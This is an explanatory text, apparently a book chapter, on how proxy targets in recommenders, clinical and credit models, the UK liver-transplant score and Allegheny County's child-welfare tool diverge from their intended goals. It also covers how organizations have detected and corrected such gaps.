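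A version of Zuckerberg's position is reasonable. Some of the lost interactions would have been between friends who enjoyed them, and an executive needs some limit on the losses a fix may cause. Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president of global affairs, made that argument in general terms in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). He denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research and wrote that some proposals have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. But to judge whether a drawback outweighs a benefit, Facebook needed to compare MSI with something else, such as the survey ratings it had been collecting since before the change.

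On August 31, 2021, Facebook announced in *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts, and more weight to how likely they were to react negatively. Facebook updated the announcement over several years. People in the tests said they saw less content they didn't find valuable, and Facebook made the change worldwide in July 2022. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of engagement metrics had come to outweigh the benefits.

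Demoting political content also had side effects. According to Social Media Today's summary of a later Journal report, views of posts from high-quality news publishers fell more than views of posts from less trusted publishers. Complaints about misinformation increased. Facebook announced another change to its handling of political content in January 2025.

### The angry reaction

Facebook employees also argued for about three years about how much weight to give emoji reactions. In 2017 the company made every reaction emoji, including the angry face, worth five likes. Tapping an emoji took slightly more effort than a like, and staff thought it showed stronger feeling. One employee warned at the time that favoring controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait.

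| | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, low-quality news and toxic posts. That July, staff circulated a proposal to cut the weight of several emoji to that of a like or less. The change was simple, since adjusting a weight is much easier than teaching software to recognize toxic comments. But it required their superiors to accept that some emotions should count for more than others. The company dropped the worldwide version at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out".

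Some employees made a serious argument for leaving the weight alone, pointing out that anger can be essential to a protest against a corrupt government and that a formula that discounts it may make such a protest harder to find. Further research seems to have changed the decision by showing that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. This was evidence about the original goal, because an interaction that the recipient dislikes is hard to call meaningful in the intended sense.

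Public relations also influenced the final weight of the reaction. According to Metz, a July 2020 proposal recorded that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

After the weight on angry reactions went to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change. Activity may have held steady because angry reactions were much rarer than likes. In 2020 people clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes. They could matter a great deal to a few posts while hardly affecting the average user, whose activity decided most experiments.

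To encourage live video, Facebook let the format's weight rise as high as 600, which helped some low-quality videos spread very quickly. It capped the weight at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever told Merrill and Oremus that the company keeps working to identify content that creates bad experiences, including posts that attract a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

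### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube had a similar problem earlier, when its recommendations aimed for clicks and so rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2011 Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive, emailed the company's leaders to argue that watch time should be the only measure of success. He recounts this in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), using the example of two videos on how to tie a bow tie. One teaches it in a minute, and the other takes ten minutes and is full of jokes. Many colleagues at Google, YouTube's parent company, would have recommended the first, but Goodrow preferred the second because people who enjoy themselves keep watching.

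YouTube made the switch in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%, as Goodrow wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). The company accepted the loss because it thought viewers would get more value, though the launch would not have met the condition Zuckerberg later set.

According to Goodrow, Shishir Mehrotra, another YouTube executive, then proposed a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, dates the goal to 2013 and its deadline to the end of 2016. YouTube reached the goal in October 2016.

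Watch time fixed one fault, but it is still a flawed target because a person may watch a video to the end and regret it, and a false but gripping video can hold people longer than an accurate one. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer on YouTube's recommendations, told The Guardian in 2018 that watch time was the priority and everything else was considered a distraction. In 2019, Mark Bergen of Bloomberg reported that employees had warned for years about false and extreme videos, and that executives focused on engagement had often discouraged them from acting.

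YouTube now also asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would give and checks it against answers kept out of training. The survey rating is this model's target, and its predictions feed into another model.

The accounts differ on why the company did this. Goodrow wrote that not all watch time is equal, and gave the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning something. Bloomberg linked the company's search for a measure of "quality watch time" to a series of scandals over the content on the site. Both could be true, since a company may know for years that its metric is imperfect and act when advertisers and journalists start to complain.

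Goodrow also describes a test in which YouTube stopped recommending some tabloid-style videos to one group of users. After three weeks, their watch time was down by about half a percent, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than before. YouTube would have started recommending the videos again if it had judged the test on the first three weeks of data.

### Choosing a short-term metric from past experiments

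A company that cares about results a year from now can't wait a year to decide on every change. It can instead use past experiments with known early and late results to find the early metric that best predicted the late results. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) develops this method using experiments from a large recommender.

Let θ be a change's true effect on the long-term outcome, such as how many people still use the service after a year. Let s be its true effects on several short-term metrics, written as a list. An experiment gives only estimates of these, ŝ, which include noise. The company wants weights w that make the combined score wᵀŝ (each estimate times its weight, added up) track θ as closely as possible in the next experiment. It therefore maximizes

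Corr(θ, wᵀŝ) = wᵀc / √[Var(θ) × wᵀ(Λ + Σ/n)w].

Here c holds the covariances between the true short-term effects and the long-term one, Λ describes how the true short-term effects vary together across experiments, and Σ/n is the noise in an experiment with n users. The best weights are proportional to

(Λ + Σ/n)⁻¹c.

The solution resembles the way an investor builds a portfolio, by balancing each asset's expected return against its risk. It also depends on n, so there is no single best metric for every experiment. With one metric the correlation simplifies to

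Corr(θ, s) × √[signal / (signal + noise)],

where signal is the variance of the true effects. Take two invented metrics, with the signal set to 1 for both:

| Metric | True correlation with the long-term result | Noise, small test | Overall, small test | Overall, test 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Survey rating | 0.8 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

Comments are the better guide in the small test, even though their true effects are half as closely related to the long-term result as those of the survey rating. In the larger test, the survey rating is much better. A company that finds surveys too noisy could therefore run bigger tests or ask more people instead of relying on comments.

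The hard part is estimating c from old experiments. The obvious method is to plot each experiment's estimated short-term effect against its estimated long-term effect and see whether they rise together. But both estimates usually come from the same users. If the group with the new ranking happens to contain more enthusiasts, it will comment more this week and visit more next year, even if the ranking did nothing. With e and u for the errors in the two estimates,

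Cov(ŝ, θ̂) = Cov(s, θ) + Cov(e, u).

The second term is the shared noise, which can easily be larger than the first term because most changes to a mature product have tiny effects. If the true covariance is −0.2 and the shared noise adds 0.5, the plot will show +0.3, and the company will adopt a metric that leads it in the wrong direction. More experiments of the same size won't help, because each one has the same bias.

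A company can estimate the shared noise from user-level data in each experiment and remove it. Tripuraneni and colleagues do this with a single statistical model of all the past experiments. A company can also split users at random and measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other, so that the errors are independent. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) adapts methods that economists use for weak evidence of cause and effect, and describes applying them at Netflix.

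These methods assume that the next change will resemble past ones. Facebook's team had used past experiments to learn which feedback led people to post more, but those experiments only added a few likes or comments to existing posts. They couldn't show what would happen when publishers everywhere started competing for comments. Someone also has to choose θ. If a company chooses the number of people who still visit after a year, a good proxy will help it keep people visiting, whether or not they are glad they stayed.

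### What court records show about time-spent goals

Several trials in 2026 examined whether companies had set out to increase the time young people spent on their apps. In a deposition recorded for New Mexico's case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, Zuckerberg acknowledged that he had at first set employees goals for increasing teenagers' time on the platform. He said that from some point in 2017 the company had "focused on other metrics" (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). That fits the timing of the MSI decision.

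Evidence from a separate trial in Los Angeles complicates this. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors Meta documents with "milestones" for daily Instagram use, rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that he had decided his teams should not have specific goals for time spent on the app. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), he called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable.

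The figures alone don't show whether a milestone was a forecast, which a company needs to plan its budget, or a target that managers expected their teams to hit. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether a team suffered for missing the milestone, or whether reviewers rejected changes that lowered time spent.

Zuckerberg reasoned that people do more of something if it is useful to them. Lanier asked whether they might also do more of it because they are addicted. Zuckerberg agreed that this could be true in general but didn't think it applied to Instagram. Time spent goes up in both cases, so Meta would need another measure to distinguish usefulness from addiction, such as whether people who have just spent an hour on the app wish they had stopped sooner.

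TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits* describes several other documents that refer to statements by Zuckerberg and Mosseri about prioritizing the time teenagers spend. In January 2025, Mosseri told creators that watch time, likes and how often people send a post to friends matter most in Instagram's ranking.

In the Los Angeles case, Lanier also questioned Goodrow about the billion hours and pointed out that Goodrow's pay had risen with the company's share price. Goodrow replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" and that it aims to give people the most value, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). He said that YouTube regards endless scrolling as a failure because it means YouTube hasn't recommended what the person wants. This is a fair point about scrolling, but that standard wouldn't count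 it as a failure if someone started a video immediately and watched for four hours.

TikTok settled with the plaintiff before the trial. The most detailed public evidence about its goals came from a lawsuit by Kentucky, after faulty redactions let reporters read internal material in 2024. TikTok had introduced a prompt that teenagers saw after 60 minutes of use, and in tests it reduced their average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. NPR reported that the company judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage, and that a project manager had written that reducing time spent was not the goal. TikTok objected that the quotations were selective. The quotations show how staff evaluated one feature, but they are weaker evidence of who set any overall goal for time spent.

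### A settlement that limits time

In August 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18. They get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which they need a parent's permission to turn off, and Meta blocks the apps by default between midnight and 6 a.m. They can also choose a feed that Meta's recommender doesn't personalize, and a parent can require it.

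These terms limit what a time target can achieve but don't replace the target. A teenager who doesn't change the setting still gets the personalized feed, and Meta still chooses which metric that feed should raise. The two-hour limit would not affect someone who used Instagram for the 46 minutes in Meta's milestone and never opened Facebook. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* makes this criticism in its title, though the group welcomed the new protections.

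An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents to check that it carries out the settlement's terms. The auditor can report concerns to a committee of attorneys general, and Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects the states to have to keep the reports confidential (quoted in Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Parents and researchers would then know no more about the ranking than they do now.

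A legislature that wanted to set the target would face a constitutional argument. When Meta (2025) sued over a California law on personalized feeds, it described its feeds as shaped by its "expressive choices", a phrase from a 2024 Supreme Court decision on free speech. If courts accept that a ranking formula is expression, a state may find it hard to tell a company how many points a comment should be worth. Meta avoided that question in the settlement by agreeing to the limits. It also made about $5 billion of its payment to the states conditional on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar restrictions and paying comparable sums.

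## Checking a deployed model for a gap between target and goal

The owner of a deployed model usually monitors it by comparing each prediction with the outcome later recorded. This catches many faults, such as a broken data feed or a change in who applies. It can't catch a poor target, because the new labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

Suppose a clinic wants to find people who need treatment for depression. It serves two groups of 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group (20%) need treatment. Doctors record a diagnosis for 90% of the people in need in the first group, but only 70% in the second. Write G for need and Y for a recorded diagnosis, and assume that doctors never diagnose depression in someone who doesn't have it. Then

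P(Y = 1) = P(G = 1) × P(Y = 1 | G = 1),

which is 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% for the first group and 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% for the second.

A model calibrated to these records will predict an average risk of 18% for the first group and 14% for the second. A year later, the clinic's analysts will find that 18% and 14% of the groups were diagnosed and conclude that the model has no error. But if the clinic offers an appointment to everyone with a score of at least 15%, a person with the first group's average score will get one and a person with the second group's average score will not.

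Monitoring can widen the gap. Suppose a doctor's office closes and the share of the second group's cases that are recorded falls from 70% to 60%. The recorded rate is now 12%, so the model's average prediction of 14% appears two points too high. If the analysts retrain the model on the new records, its average prediction will fall to 12%, although 20% of the group still need treatment.

### When the decision hides the outcome

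A lender can observe repayment only for the loans it makes, and a court can observe whether defendants return for trial only for those a judge releases. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels because the organization's own decisions determine which cases have a label.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. The default rate among approved applicants is 5%, and the lender's accuracy figures cover only this group. Among all 1,000, the default rate could be anywhere from 3%, if everyone the lender refused would have repaid, to 43%, if none of them would have.

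*The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) simulates a bank that keeps retraining its model on the applicants it accepted. The simulation used three sets of past loans and credit card accounts with known outcomes, which showed whether the people the simulated bank refused would have repaid. The bank trained its first model on a random sample, then repeatedly accepted only the new applicants the model predicted would repay and retrained on the enlarged set of customers. Over time the model's precision and recall improved while its accuracy fell slightly. Scarone and Baeza-Yates call the improvement an illusion, because the bank was losing more and more information about the people it refused. The simulation probably understates the problem, since everyone in the original data had already received credit.

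A lender can learn whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay by approving a small random share of them. If 20 of 100 such borrowers default and each default costs $3,000, the lender loses $60,000, less the interest from the other 80. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random, but where it assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can study people whom a lenient judge released and a stricter one would probably have detained. They still can't learn what defendants whom every judge detains would have done if released.

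Complete labels would not fix a poor target. The random approvals would show the lender how many of these borrowers fall 30 days behind, but not whether 30 days is the right definition of default.

### Measuring the goal on a sample

The main sources of evidence from outside the usual labels differ a good deal in cost and speed:

| Check | Main cost | Time to a result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
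| A second outcome, measured on a sample | Tests or interviews for hundreds or thousands of people | Weeks to months | People who refuse; errors that both measures share |
| Calibration against that outcome, by group | An analyst's time | Days, once the sample exists | Gaps in groups too small to analyze |
| User surveys | Users' patience; large samples | Days to weeks | People who don't answer; harm to people who don't use the service |
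| A long holdback | Some users go without the new version | Six months to several years | Changes that reach both groups, such as what publishers post |
| Complaints and overrides | Staff time to read and sort them | Can begin on the first day | People who don't know that a score exists |
| Data access for outside researchers | Legal work, privacy protection | Months to years | Anything the organization never recorded |

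The clinic could have a clinician interview 500 randomly chosen people in each group. In the second group, the interviews would find that about 20% need treatment, with a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 1.8 points.

The clinic could then be confident that the model's 14% is too low, but not yet that the model treats the groups differently. The model is 2 points too low in one group and 6 points too low in the other, and that 4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

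The clinic would learn more for the same money by interviewing only people without a recorded diagnosis, because the errors it is looking for must be among them. In the first group, 20 of these 820 people need treatment (2.4%), and in the second, 60 of 860 do (7.0%). With 500 interviews per group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so a gap of about 4.5 points would be clear.

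By interviewing people across the whole range of scores, the clinic can also check whether people in different groups with the same score have the same need, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients' illnesses. Michigan's researchers similarly tested Epic's sepsis model against a definition of sepsis other than the vendor's. If the clinic then considers a new target, it can use the label-choice test described earlier to see whether the new target would change who gets help.

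The interview is a proxy too. Someone who avoids doctors may also refuse to talk to the clinician, and then both measures will miss the same person.

### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

A social media company can get a second outcome by asking its users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this without Twitter's help in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from.

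The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations), and more partisanship and hostility to the reader's political opponents (both by 0.24). After reading the selected tweets, readers felt worse about their opponents. They also felt angrier, sadder, more anxious and slightly happier, so the ranking seems to have favored emotional content in general.

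For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They liked the ranking's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed. A company that looked only at time spent would have missed that users would rather have seen other political tweets.

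Milli and colleagues then sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by their answers (yes, indifferent or no) and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A feed ranked by what people say they want may therefore show them even less of what their opponents think.

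In a variant of the method, the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by ranking the less hostile one higher instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. However, choosing ten tweets out of 20 is a weak test of either method, because half of the 20 were there only because Twitter expected engagement. A platform could choose from thousands, including civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study captured their feeds at a single point in time.

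### What platforms learn from surveys and holdbacks

Platforms have run many such checks, though they seldom publish them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven platforms, along with leaked and published evidence. Five of the platforms said they already asked users about individual posts. Like YouTube, some also predict how users who don't respond would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation.

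Whoever writes a survey question to check a model is choosing another proxy, and the wording can change the answers. Participants at the workshop had often found large differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. A company can also choose wording that produces the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

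Broad questions are even harder to use, because changes in ranking usually move measures such as well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, a company needs about 6,300 answers in each group. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". For example, a company can more easily find out whether fewer strangers are contacting teenagers than whether teenagers are happier.

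Holdbacks can detect effects that take years to appear. Facebook kept a random group of users on a version of its feed with fewer penalties for low-quality posts such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. YouTube saw a similar reversal in its test on tabloid-style videos.

A holdback can also test the reason a company gave for a change. Zuckerberg justified the 2018 switch to meaningful social interactions partly by saying it would benefit people's well-being. That year, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and compared users who had the new ranking with a group kept off it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. This doesn't rule out a small benefit, or a harm that reached both groups, such as angrier posts from publishers.

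### Experiments from outside the company

Outside researchers can now change a feed as well as observe it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down, and another added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

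On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but a 2025 experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar one, of 2.1 points, after ten days of showing people less hostile political content. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, so X's own ranking was apparently not the best available for keeping people on the site.

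The same experiment shows why one extra measure may not be enough. Adding news reduced hostility between parties, but people who saw it reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced hostility about as much, without clearly worsening people's experiences. A company that measured only hostility would have had no reason to prefer either approach. Stray and colleagues couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, or learn how publishers would respond if every user had the new ranking.

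A check can also fail because it comes too late. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users in 2023 to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events shifted toward conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change, probably because the algorithm leads users to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appear in the chronological feed.

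If a ranking's effects persist after it is switched off, a company can't measure them by switching it off for existing users. It needs a comparison group that is held back from the ranking before ever being exposed to it. The evidence for this persistence is good but not conclusive, because only about a quarter of participants had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, and their views may have been more or less easily changed than those of the rest.

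Software is making simpler audits cheaper. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's algorithmic feed contained 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarizing content than the feed of followed accounts. Auditors can repeat an automated audit after every change to the ranking, but it measures only what the feed contains, so they still have to ask users whether they wanted to see it.

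### What European law lets researchers see

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can now also apply for internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines. They can request data that is already public on the site, such as posts and their view counts, directly from the company. Researchers at nonprofits can qualify as well as academics. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

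Researchers who want a platform's internal data apply to a national regulator, under detailed rules that took effect on October 29, 2025. For many large US companies, this is Ireland's regulator, because their European headquarters are there. The project must help people understand a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or children, or assess what the platform is doing about such a risk. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data.

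The rules list A/B test results and data about recommendations among the things researchers can request, so in principle a researcher could ask for every experiment in which comments went up and survey ratings went down. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

The Act gives researchers access to data, but they can't require a platform to ask users a new question or try a different weight in its ranking. Studies like those of Milli and Stray will therefore still need their own volunteers. The right of access also doesn't cover a hospital's risk scores or a bank's credit model.

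### Complaints and overrides

Complaints are often the easiest evidence to collect, but few people make them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms find that only a few percent of users use the controls that change what they see. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. The number of people who use a setting is therefore a poor measure of how many would prefer it.

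Feedback from the few users who respond can still be useful. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the small X that hides a post to predict what other people would dislike. In a test, using these predictions raised the share of posts that users considered worth their time by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. Some people report posts just to silence an opponent, so platforms limit how much any one user's reports count.

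Staff overrides can reveal a gap between target and goal. If nurses can add patients to a call list that a model generates, the hospital should record whom they add and why, then follow up on those patients. If many of them turn out to be very ill and come from the same neighborhood, the target probably misses something there. An empty override log is harder to interpret, because staff may agree with the model or may have stopped questioning it.

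### The UK's liver-transplant score

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report that doctors couldn't override the score that ranked their patients for a liver transplant, and patients couldn't appeal.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system, introduced the score in March 2018. Before then, hospitals received livers by region and chose among their own patients mainly by need. The new scheme ranks most adult patients nationally for each liver from a brain-dead donor. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aims were more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

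The target, however, stops at five years. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with the liver, minus their estimated five-year survival on the list. If T₁ and T₀ are the years a patient would live with and without the transplant, this amounts to

score = E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)].

Take two invented patients whose survival is known exactly:

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
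|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 2 | 35 | 33 | 3 |
| Aged 65 | 0.5 | 15 | 14.5 | 4.5 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. The developers chose five years because data for that period were "readily available" and longer follow-up data were not.

Real patients' scores follow this pattern. Researchers calculated scores for 1,808 patients of the transplant unit in Edinburgh, filling in missing details with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups' liver disease did not differ in severity on standard measures. Median predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same in both groups, at 1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger, out of a possible 1,826. Without a transplant, it was 263 days for the older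 group and 861 for the younger. Because the cap removes most of the variation in survival after a transplant, the score mainly ranks people by how soon they would die without one.

That is a defensible way to allocate livers. A person with nine months to live has a strong claim, and the scheme appears to have reduced early deaths on the waiting list, one of its two aims. But the NHS had presented the score as a measure of benefit, and younger patients were losing out because of a limit in the data, not because anyone had decided that their later years mattered less.

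### Who noticed, and how the health service replied

In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group pointed out to the NHS through official channels that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The developers also had evidence from simulating the scheme on patients whose records they hadn't used to build it, which Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Narayanan and colleagues think the results contained clear signs that the score wasn't doing what its designers intended, and say it is unclear why nobody acted on the warning.

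In a March 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to another fault in the model. It had predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the list than otherwise identical patients without it, so cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. NHS Blood and Transplant had already revised the estimates in October 2022 to correct this, but kept the five-year horizon.

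That November, the Financial Times reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, had learned of the score by accident. When she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She worked out the effect of age without needing the formula, by changing the age in an online calculator that Harrison's team had built and seeing how the score changed.

A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority. NHS Blood and Transplant disputed this, saying that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score and another 285 by other routes. These figures show that young adults could get a liver through the score, but not whether their chances were fair. According to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, NHS figures showed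 that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) covers registrations, offers, deaths on the waiting list, and survival 90 days and one year after a transplant. It found no significant change in survival at either point, but it did find a change in the mix of recipients' ages. Deciding whether that was a problem requires a view of what the mix should be. None of the outcomes in the review's summary measures how many years a transplant adds to a recipient's life.

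In March 2025, the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* invited patients to contribute to a formal review of the scheme. The draft report that September recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed an appeals process, a tool for calculating scores, and a measure of need that could include quality of life. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, welcomed these changes in its response, *NLOS*, but worried that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

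The proposals would change the goal as well as the target. A score based on need would no longer be meant to measure years gained, so extending the horizon beyond five years would matter less than deciding what counts as need.

Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had signed the critical letter in *The Lancet*. The announcement gave no date for a new score.

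## Changing the target of a model in use

By the time someone shows that a target doesn't match the goal, staff have usually built their routines around the score. A new target changes who is on the list, and rules that refer to the old score may have to change too. Few organizations describe this work publicly, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has published reports on several versions of the tool that scores its child-welfare calls. That tool went from two targets to one in 2018.

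### Finding the fault

If nurses complain that a hospital's call list leaves out sick patients, the problem could come from the model's target, its inputs or its threshold.

- If those patients rank just below the cut-off, the order may be fine, and the hospital may only need a lower threshold and another nurse.
- If the model predicts its own target badly for them, perhaps because one clinic's bills stopped arriving, the analysts should repair the inputs.
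- If the model predicts its target well for them, but a separate measure of illness shows that they are sicker than other patients with the same scores, the target is at fault.

A new target needs new labels. The hospital may already have them in its files, as it does when it switches from predicting bills to predicting diagnoses. Otherwise, staff have to start recording the new outcome and wait for enough data. The analysts then train a new model, ideally changing only the target. Epic changed more than the target when it revised its sepsis predictor.

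### Same totals, different patients

Before switching, the analysts should score the same patients with both models and keep the new scores hidden from staff. In this invented example, each model flags 300 of 10,000 patients for extra care, and 180 patients are on both lists:

| | New model flags | New model doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model flags | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Old model doesn't flag | 120 | 9,580 | 9,700 |
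| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

With the new target, 120 people, or 40% of the current list, would lose the service, and another 120 would gain it. A manager might miss this change by looking only at the program's size, which stays the same, and at the share of patients for whom the two models give the same result, which is 97.6% because most patients are on neither list.

To compare the models, the hospital needs to examine only these 240 people. Suppose clinicians review 60 people who would lose the program and 60 who would gain it, without knowing which model chose them. They find that 15 people in the first group (25%) and 36 in the second (60%) need the program. The standard error of this 35-point difference is about 8 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Among all 240 people, the switch would add about 72 who need the program and drop about 30 who need it.

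That is a good reason to switch, but the 30 are no healthier than before. The hospital could let current patients finish the program, which would temporarily require up to 120 extra places, or it could let doctors refer people back.

The old threshold of $20,000 in predicted costs can't be applied to a model that predicts the number of illnesses, so the analysts have to find a new one that selects as many patients as the nurses can see. The new model also needs its own approval, because the committee that accepted a prediction of costs never considered a prediction of illness. The committee should see the table and the clinicians' findings. The hospital should tell staff what the score now predicts and when the change takes effect, and give patients who lose the service a reason and a way to appeal.

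### Dropping repeat reports in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's call screeners take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation of the most serious reports, such as those of physical or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, about four in five, which concern problems such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored these calls from 1 to 20 for screeners, based on county records about the family.

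*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool's first version, which contained two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The other predicted whether a child whose case the county didn't investigate would be reported again in that time. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. In the developers' example, an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat report, and a younger child scores 7 and 11, so the screener sees 15.

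On November 29, 2018, the county introduced a second version that predicts only removal. With the same removal scores, the screener would now see a 12. Allegheny County (2019) attributed the new version to an independent evaluation and a commitment to continuous improvement, but Vaithianathan and colleagues give more specific reasons for dropping repeat reports. A custody dispute can produce many calls about the same issue without a child being in serious danger. Black children are more overrepresented in initial reports than at any later stage, so a model that predicts reports tends to repeat the imbalance. Screeners were also less convinced that calls with high scores for repeat reports deserved investigation. When the developers compared the scores with injuries treated at Pittsburgh's children's hospital, the repeat-report model added nothing to the removal model.

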